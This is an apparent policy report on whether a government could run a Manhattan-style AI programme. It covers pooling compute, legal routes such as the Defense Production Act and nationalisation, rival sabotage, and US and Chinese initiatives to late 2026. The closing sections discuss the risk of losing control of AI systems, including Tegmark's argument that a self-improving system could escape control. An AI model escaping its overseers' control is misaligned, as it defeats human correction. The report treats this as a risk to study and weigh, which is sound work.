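State money could matter more if private investors became less willing to fund AI. Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Investors also tend to fund expansion in stages, waiting to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next. A government could bear the risk of building sooner, as the US government did for vaccine factories in Operation Warp Speed. There is little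 sign yet that this is needed. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* described private financing for more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, though only the first $35 billion had closed.

### How much is left to pool?

Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. Much of the rest went to running other companies' models or selecting the posts and advertisements shown on social media.

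A government could therefore pool a little or a lot. The modest version would merge the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

- OpenAI, 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind, 1.58 million
- Anthropic, 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs, 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.62 million

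The five add up to 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had. That is less than Berg and Ho's factor of 4 to 5, and equals about 11 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. The estimates are rough. If Google DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of Epoch's range, the factor would be 2.8.

An ambitious programme would take over the machines of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so the five companies had around 11 million, or 6.5 times OpenAI's total. Taking them over would gain the programme about 16 months. The state would also have to cut off cloud customers and shut down services that earn money, and some of the machines are in other countries.

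The state could also get more compute by moving the chips that laboratories use to serve customers into research. In 2025, OpenAI split its chips roughly equally between research and serving its users, who numbered about a billion. Using all of them for research would double its research compute, which would speed up progress by another six months. A government might do this in a war, but it would lose the customers who help pay for the chips.

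Companies are already pooling some compute themselves, which reduces how much a state would gain by adding everyone else's chips to the leader's. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing a third faster than the industry, their joint share of world compute would double in two and a half years.

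### The projection and the machines of 2026

American companies may already own more AI compute than Berg and Ho expected a national project to have in late 2027. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. If sales were 2.5 times as high in 2026 and the five large owners kept the same share, they would have about 38 million of a total of about 53 million by the end of the year.

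Yet the largest training runs are far below the projected size. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than Grok 3. Developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so one of them may well have trained a larger model, but the gap is enormous. The table compares Grok 4's training run with what various collections of chips could do in 100 days, assuming Berg and Ho's utilisation rate and 8-bit arithmetic.

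| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (its actual run, for comparison) | | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Colossus 2, the largest data centre | 1.1 million | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| All of OpenAI's chips, December 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Five leading developers, December 2025 | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Three years of spending at the Manhattan share | 8.6 million | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
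| Three years of spending at NASA's share | 17 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Berg and Ho's total for the United States, end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

By these figures, OpenAI alone could have done a training run more than twenty times the size of Grok 4's if it had stopped everything else for 100 days. But its customers were using the chips, and so were researchers running experiments. A state project would also need chips for experiments, so a sensible director would attempt less than the largest numbers in the table, which show what is physically possible.

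No single data centre will be large enough for a 2 × 10²⁹ run for some time. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what the run needs.

### Chips, memory and power stations

Pooling existing resources is quicker than building new ones. According to Epoch AI, a developer can buy chips in about six months and build an ordinary data centre in one to two years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and building a new cutting-edge one takes four to five years. As a rule of thumb, Epoch says, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model.

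Determined builders have beaten these averages. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Epoch originally cited late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, but its newer data show the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. Because companies already build this quickly, a government would have less delay to remove. It could probably help most by speeding up permits, which companies can't grant themselves.

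Memory is harder to secure. Every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as a tightening constraint as models grow. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. The US government could use legal powers to put its own orders first with American suppliers, but that wouldn't increase production capacity.

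The crisis most likely to start a programme could also threaten some of its chip supply. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, where Nvidia's most advanced chips are made, would make their projection too optimistic. When the Manhattan Project was short of copper, it borrowed silver to use instead, but there is no obvious substitute for Taiwan's chip factories.

Time is a bigger obstacle than cost when building power stations. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of gas-fired capacity would cost about $8 billion, or about 3% of a $244 billion budget, so a state could pay several times the normal price for early delivery. But very large plants have historically taken about five years to build, and by 2026 there were waiting lists for gas turbines. An urgent project would do better to take power from existing plants, leaving less for their current users.

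### Tests that have to wait their turn

Developers scale up from a small model to one a thousand times larger in stages. They first run experiments and "derisking runs", trial versions at intermediate sizes that reveal faults before the expensive run begins. Each has to finish before developers can use its results in the next. If a project grows its runs a thousandfold in three tenfold steps, and each step takes 100 days of training plus two months of testing, the three steps take 16 months, however many chips the project has.

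More compute allows more experiments to run at once. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) wrote that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A pooled project could try many ideas in parallel, but somebody would still have to think of them and interpret the results.

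The time saved by adding compute depends on how much of the project is spent waiting for computers. If a model takes 24 months to develop and half of that is computing time, four times the compute cuts the computing from 12 months to 3. The whole project then takes 15 months, which is 1.6 times as fast.

Few people can do the rest of the work. The specialists who matter most at the leading laboratories probably number in the hundreds, and companies already compete fiercely for them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay to some of those he wanted to hire and hand-delivered soup to them. A state can't train more such people in two or three years. It could stop rival teams from repeating one another's experiments, which may be worth as much as the extra chips, and let them share methods that companies now keep secret. But some researchers would refuse to work for a government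 or move to a guarded site, and merging five organisations would take months. If it took six, that would use up over half of the 11 months gained by pooling the five developers' chips.

### What the extra compute would buy

Even a project that got all its chips at once might gain less from them than the totals suggest. In the scaling formula from the last section, with the illustrative exponent of 0.05, multiplying compute by 4.5 reduces the removable part of a model's error by about 7%. Training with 300 times Grok 3's compute would reduce it by about 25% from Grok 3's level. Small reductions in this error have sometimes accompanied large improvements in what a model can do, but not predictably.

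A model's size and ability can be only loosely linked. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments. So compute still seems to matter a great deal, but as much for the research it makes possible as for the size of the final training run.

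That is an argument for giving a state project plenty of chips and against judging it by one enormous model. It also suggests a year's lead in compute would give a project without the best methods less than a year's lead in ability. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index of capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. Nobody knows whether another tenfold increase in compute would close that gap.

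The gain could be larger if AI systems did much of the research, because a project with several times as many chips could run several times as many of these systems. But they would still have to wait for large training runs to finish, as human researchers do.

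## How could a state take charge of AI development, and what would rivals do?

Pooling the chips of the five leading developers might put a state project about 11 months ahead, but those chips belong to companies that are already using them, so the government would first need some control over the companies. The table lists the main ways to get that control in the United States, from weakest to strongest, with a project shared by several countries at the end.

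| Form | Who owns the models | Who commands | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and purchase guarantees | The company | The company, within the contract | Settled |
| Priority orders | The company | The company, which serves the government first | Settled for existing products, largely untested beyond them |
| Minority stake | The company | Its managers, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Lawful by agreement, doubtful by force |
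| One licensed company | The company | The company, under a regulator | Needs a new law |
| Merged public-private project | Whoever the partners agree on | A director who answers to the government | Possible by agreement, contested by force |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Needs Congress and compensation |
| Project shared by allies | The partners, as their agreement provides | A council or the leading state | Needs an international agreement and laws at home |

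Only a merged project or nationalisation clearly meets the definition of a Manhattan-style programme, because both put pooled resources under one state's direction. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, defines nationalisation more loosely, arguing that it begins with equity stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and so has already begun. But a government with a few per cent of a company's shares can't order it to merge with a competitor or stop a training run.

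### Buying from the companies

A state that contracts with an AI developer gets the terms it can negotiate. Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract barred the military from using Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused the clause.

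President Trump responded by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reported, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In September a divided federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, saying the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

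A large customer can therefore hurt a supplier badly by excluding it. But the government would also lose that supplier's models, which makes exclusion an awkward threat for a programme meant to bring the best developers together.

The economist Sebastien Laye proposes a friendlier arrangement in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). The government would set tests for an AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one, help coordinate compute and protect the companies from spies. Laye is certain that this would succeed within a year, but he gives no evidence for that timeline. He also reports a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but their reasons still apply, since the best researchers work for a handful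 of companies.

Guaranteed government purchases would probably do little to speed up AI, because AI companies already have plenty of customers. Such purchases might do more for things ordinary customers won't pay for, such as data centres that can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government most often uses it to place priority orders, which a company must fill before it serves anyone else. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that such an order would put the government first in the queue for an AI product the company already sells, and the law on this is well established.

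The president can go further by requiring a company to accept a contract, or by allocating materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, and Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. He could have asked for the same model without the contract's restrictions. The government would say that only the terms of sale had changed, and Anthropic would say that it didn't sell an unrestricted model to anybody. Or he could have ordered the company to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and federal rules normally let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply.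 Forced retraining might also violate freedom of speech if courts regard training decisions as expression, which is unsettled.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Courts didn't get to decide whether the Act allows this because, according to the legal site Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the idea in favour of exclusion. The threat may still have been useful. Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

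A Manhattan-style programme would mainly need time on data centres. Compute is scarce and physical, like copper in 1951, so the government would probably have a better case for rationing it than for rewriting a model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a project with enough of the country's compute could in effect prevent large training runs anywhere else without the state owning any companies. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

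The Act's powers are also temporary, so a programme lasting several years would need a longer-lasting legal basis. Most of the powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a bill in Congress proposed to extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably keep placing orders under some old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

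### Shares and licences

How much control a state gets from a stake in a company depends on the kind of share it holds. Ordinary shares usually carry votes in proportion to their number, while non-voting shares carry none. A "golden share" can give its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the holder's investment. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and has a golden share in US Steel, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026).

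In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought harmful. With half the votes in every large developer, the fund could stop a company's plans and perhaps push the companies to work together. In *Automatic for the people?*, Dolan asks whether AI companies might eventually become state-run utilities.

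*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. Reason replies that a company doesn't owe the state anything for using humanity's past work. It also points to the alarm over Facebook's dominance in the 2010s, which looked overdone once teenagers lost interest. That comparison works for chatbots, since customers can switch, but probably not for a superintelligence whose owner no longer needed customers. Kalash prefers small non-voting stakes that pay their returns into a public fund. Citizens would share in the profits, but the government would gain no control over what the companies build.

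Licensing one company would give the government more direct control. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly for much of the twentieth century, and Congress could let one developer train the most capable models on similar terms. The company would own its models and hire its own staff, while a regulator approved the important steps. No American law provides for this, and investors in the excluded companies would fight it hard.

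Such a licence would be easiest to enforce by controlling access to chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. His system would be open to any developer that complies, but a government could use the same rule to admit only one.

### Merging the companies or taking them over

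The DPA may offer a legal route to a merged project. It allows "voluntary agreements" between the government and private firms, which let firms cooperate in ways that might otherwise break competition law. Trump invoked that part of the law for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Officials had spent nine months preparing the agreements, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers could perhaps share chips and methods under a similar agreement, but they would have to consent, and they would bargain hard over who owned the resulting model.

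Hastings-Woodhouse describes how to govern such a project without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would create a board of technical experts, which would have to approve training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Companies' thresholds for new tests ranged from a doubling of effective compute at OpenAI to a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind.

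For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause. These powers would be unusual in a crash programme, where leaders normally answer for the schedule above all else, and a director in a hurry would be tempted to bypass them.

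Full nationalisation would not require the companies' consent. But in 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime. The Constitution also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property.

Ackerman sees nationalising the AI companies as a question of sovereignty and thinks their owners should get nothing. Some readers took his October column as a call for a bailout, and one cited what France had paid for the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) rejects compensating owners as France did and proposes using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to seize the companies.

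The law is a poor fit for his plan. Business Today notes that the DPA doesn't typically allow the government to seize companies and that the government must pay for what it orders. A lawful takeover would probably need a new act of Congress and enormous compensation.

### A project shared by allies

A strict "CERN for AI" would copy the laboratory's rules, under which member states vote on the budget and anyone can read the results. Openness suits particle physics, but publishing a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of controlling it. An allied project could keep CERN's shared funding but would have to give up much of its openness.

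Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, add money as results came in, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He also proposes an international agency to monitor AI regulation, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. States without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips, so access to those chips would be the main incentive to join.

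He thinks a shared project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single state or a large technology company. Allies would also bring leverage. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

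Belfield expected training to cost so much that only the richest companies and states could compete. American companies have since paid for it themselves, so allies now matter more for their factories than for their money.

Washington would presumably expect to command the project, and its partners would want guarantees about how it used the models. CERN's members took four years to approve their collider after scientists endorsed it. Governments that felt threatened might move faster, but they would have to agree on who may use a superintelligence, which is harder than agreeing on how to fund a collider.

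### One project or several?

Security is a good reason to want a single project, because one project would need only one set of defences. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research which found that AI companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no developer had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably defeat criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. But a single project would put every secret in one place, where one well-placed spy could take far more. The government could also help several companies defend themselves without merging them.

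A single project would also be easier to halt. Companies in a race have little reason to stop on their own, but one director could stop every large training run in the country. The director might not want to, however, because a programme with a rival and a deadline gains momentum, as the Manhattan Project did when it continued after Germany surrendered.

Merging the companies would remove some useful competition, since rivals have an incentive to find faults in one another's products. Even if the director kept several teams, as Groves did, they would share a budget and an employer, and the director might close one for reasons unrelated to its results. Some of the best researchers would also leave. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who might not get security clearance, and the DPA does not stop employees from resigning.

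A single project would also leave power concentrated, as Gibbons warned. A ruler who wants to abuse power normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler would need fewer of them. Hastings-Woodhouse includes a power grab from inside among the emergencies a project should plan for. Her expert board would provide some protection, but not much if the president could dismiss its members at will.

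Keeping several companies only partly solves this, because one might pull far ahead and give its chief executive similar power. A reasonable compromise would keep the companies separate but impose common security rules and give the government clear authority to halt training. That would provide most of the security and control of a merger, but lose the gain from pooling chips, which matters less if the closest rival is well behind.

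### Could a state hide the project?

A large AI project would be much harder to conceal than the Manhattan Project. In 1943 the US Army could build whole towns in Tennessee and Washington State without the public learning what they were for. Belfield describes the most advanced AI as dependent on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". His estimate of the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is fairly low, but at 5 gigawatts it is still about as much as a city of a million people uses.

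Commercial satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines as they go up. Thousands of construction workers carry phones, and electricity companies have to plan years ahead for such a customer. Publicly traded chipmakers publish their sales, so an order for millions of chips would be hard to miss.

But a satellite can't see what the chips are calculating. A government could take over part of an existing data centre and train a secret model there without changing how the building looks from above. Cloud customers would notice if much of their capacity vanished, so this would work better for a modest project than for one that pooled the whole country's compute. New methods are even easier to hide, because they may exist only in a few people's heads and some files.

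Rivals can detect a secret project when its researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If a few hundred well-known AI researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services would draw a similar conclusion. A rival would probably know that a large project existed but not how close it was to success, which might alarm its leaders more than full knowledge would.

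### Race, copy or steal

A rival could respond by starting its own programme. An open American bid for AGI, meant to win a race with China, might start one by persuading China's leaders to adopt a goal they don't seem to have now.

Copying a leading model costs a rival less than racing to build one. When a company releases a model to the public, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. A state project that kept its models locked away would make this harder, but it would also forgo the income and wide testing that come with public release.

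Theft becomes more attractive as the project becomes more secretive, because rivals can learn less by legal means. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so a rival short of compute would gain less from it. But stealing a finished model is so much cheaper than training one that an intelligence service would surely try.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival that expected to lose the race might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods range from secret cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence,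 and the threat alone may keep progress slow.

A simple inequality captures the rival's choice. Sabotage is worth it if

*r* × *L* > *C*

where *r* is how much the attack reduces the other side's chance of dominance, *L* is what the rival would lose under that dominance, and *C* is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 15, in arbitrary units. An attack that cuts the chance of dominance from 50% to 30% saves the rival 20 on average, so it pays. If spare chips and backup copies limit the reduction to ten percentage points, the attack saves only 10 and doesn't pay.

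The decision to attack a rival's AI project depends on guesses that two governments may make very differently. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for anything else. A data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one serving chatbots, so a state could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Nuclear powers also threaten to retaliate only after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to strike a country that has not attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons.

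In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) raise another difficulty. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They note that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting its models but weak enough for rival states to watch the work and disrupt it. A national project would aim to keep everyone out, so better security would weaken the deterrence. Rivals can probably see and disrupt projects today because training needs so many chips, but better training methods might change that.

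These objections make MAIM an unreliable way of keeping the peace, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. A government that believed a rival was months from permanent dominance might attack even if the theory behind the attack was poor. It might attack a private American project for the same reason, though a declared national programme would leave less doubt about the aim.

### The case against trying

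Barnett and Scher call a US national project "unacceptably dangerous". To succeed, it would have to:

- keep its lead over other countries;
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists;
- avoid a war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- keep control of its own AI systems;
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other states;
- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home.

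A plan that needs all seven of these to go right can easily fail even if each one looks likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% each, it would be about 48%. The numbers are illustrative, and the real tasks aren't independent. For example, a long lead would give the project more time to make its systems safe.

The paper also rates the risk of four possible futures. "Lock-in" here means that a harmful system, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

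| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project would reduce misuse compared with the present arrangement but make war and lock-in more likely, without reducing the risk of losing control. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the overall comparison depends heavily on the risk of losing control. Someone who expected alignment (making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend) to be easy would rate the national project much better.

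Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls an AGI race a "suicide race". He argues that a system better than people at research could improve itself, and that nobody could control the result. He describes this as a scientific consensus, which overstates the agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little consensus on how hard alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, because a project with a deadline might build such a system before anyone knows how hard it is to align.

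Barnett and Scher would rather see governments build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, then halt it until researchers can show that it is safe to resume. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and might last for decades. Any such agreement would need verification. Belfield describes one method, which is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a national project to develop such tools, so that its leaders could still negotiate if they found they couldn't build AGI safely.

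## What have governments started in AI, and where do they stand?

By December 2026 no government had announced a Manhattan-style programme for advanced AI. The US government leaves development of the most capable models to companies, and the Chinese government spreads its money across the whole industry. The state project closest to the definition is a Chinese effort to build a chipmaking machine.

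### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and officials compared it to the Manhattan Project from the start. It connects government supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets into one platform for researchers, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Its stated aims do not include building AGI.

Teams from national laboratories, universities and companies apply together for funding. They usually keep the rights to their inventions, and the government gets permission to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and has started 297 projects, or about 6% of the proposals.

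In October the Department of Energy gave twelve of the teams larger awards totalling $159 million, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a detailed computer model of an experimental fusion device so that engineers can test settings before trying them on the device itself. Others will design enzymes, map underground heat or run particle accelerators automatically. These are sensible research projects, but they have little in common except their tools.

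The table compares the mission's first-year sums with 0.4% of American GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share. With GDP at $32 trillion, that share is $128 billion a year.

| Item | Sum | Relative to $128 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | 4% |
| Contributions from companies | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.9% |
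| Senate draft for Genesis work, 2027 | $467.8 million | 0.4% |

Even these percentages are generous. The agencies haven't promised to spend $5 billion every year, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, calls it a "decade-long endeavor". The companies are paying largely in kind, with computing time, access to their models, and tokens (the small chunks of text by which they charge for a model's use). If they valued these contributions at list prices, the cost to them is less than $2.5 billion.

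Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, FedScoop reported. The Senate's draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, so Genesis would get less than 1% of it. Stopgap funding at last year's level runs out on 11 December. Gil says funding already limits what the mission can do. He has also denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for the mission, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

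The goal also weakens the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Gil wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion that Americans spend on research and development each year. That would take growth of about 7% a year, but there is no agreed way to measure the impact of research, so a director could claim success or failure on much the same evidence. Gil and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by a single outcome when they spoke at a supercomputing conference in November.

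Genesis therefore has only one of the four features of a Manhattan-style programme, which is that a state started and directs it. Agencies and companies keep control of most of their resources, spending is small, and the programme has many goals. It is closer to a large grant programme with shared equipment. But if a president wanted a crash programme, the Department of Energy would be an obvious choice to lead it, because it already runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

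### An accord and a task force

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 asks them to do four things, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026):

- monitor their models during training;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor;
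- set up an independent committee to receive the team's reports.

Most of this resembles financial auditing. It could produce useful safety information, but it gives the government no say over what AI companies build or how they use their chips.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group answers to the president and his chief of staff.

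The force has powerful members but modest tasks. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government's role should be. They will also review how agencies learn of AI hacks and other failures, and how the government could respond better under existing laws, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force won't work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Justice Department's November task force, which deals with crime and foreign misuse, will be the department's main contact with this force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

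The name suggests a more ambitious project than the one Trump created. Five days before announcing the force, he had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). On 28 November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported. An American official who speaks of leading in "super intelligence" may therefore only mean selling more AI products such as chatbots.

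Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A government that believed this strongly might want its own programme, and the February report would be a natural place to propose one. But Trump seems to be relying on American companies to be first, since he opposes regulation partly because he thinks it would slow them in their race with China.

### Federal shares in AI companies

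The US government has come closer to owning part of the AI industry than to directing it. Senior officials discussed taking stakes in AI developers after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched the idea, according to *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might fund a dividend for every American household. Anthropic was not in such talks in June, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*.

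In July the Financial Times reported talks about giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. Altman wanted the other leading developers to accept similar terms, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government*. No agreement appears to have followed. In October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and more if the company's value rises. Anthropic owns the fund, so the government gets no money or votes.

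Elsewhere, the administration has announced 43 equity deals worth about $30 billion, including 14 in semiconductors, according to another Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest of the chip deals was $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel. Several departments make these deals and nobody manages the whole portfolio, so the government would struggle to use it to direct one national project.

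A stake in an AI company could even weaken the government's control over it. In The Wire China, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang warns that a government with shares may hesitate to act against the company on safety or competition, and might feel obliged to rescue it in a crisis. The risk is greatest if the dividends go to households, because millions of voters would then want the share price to rise.

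### How the Chinese state invests

The best-known AI instrument of China's new whole-nation system is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) from the third of China's large semiconductor funds. It has a similar purpose to that fund and invests in everything from chip design to applications so that Chinese developers need fewer foreign suppliers.

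China's GDP is roughly 140 trillion yuan, so a programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost about 560 billion yuan a year. The AI fund's entire capital is about a ninth of that, although other state bodies spend a great deal more on their own projects.

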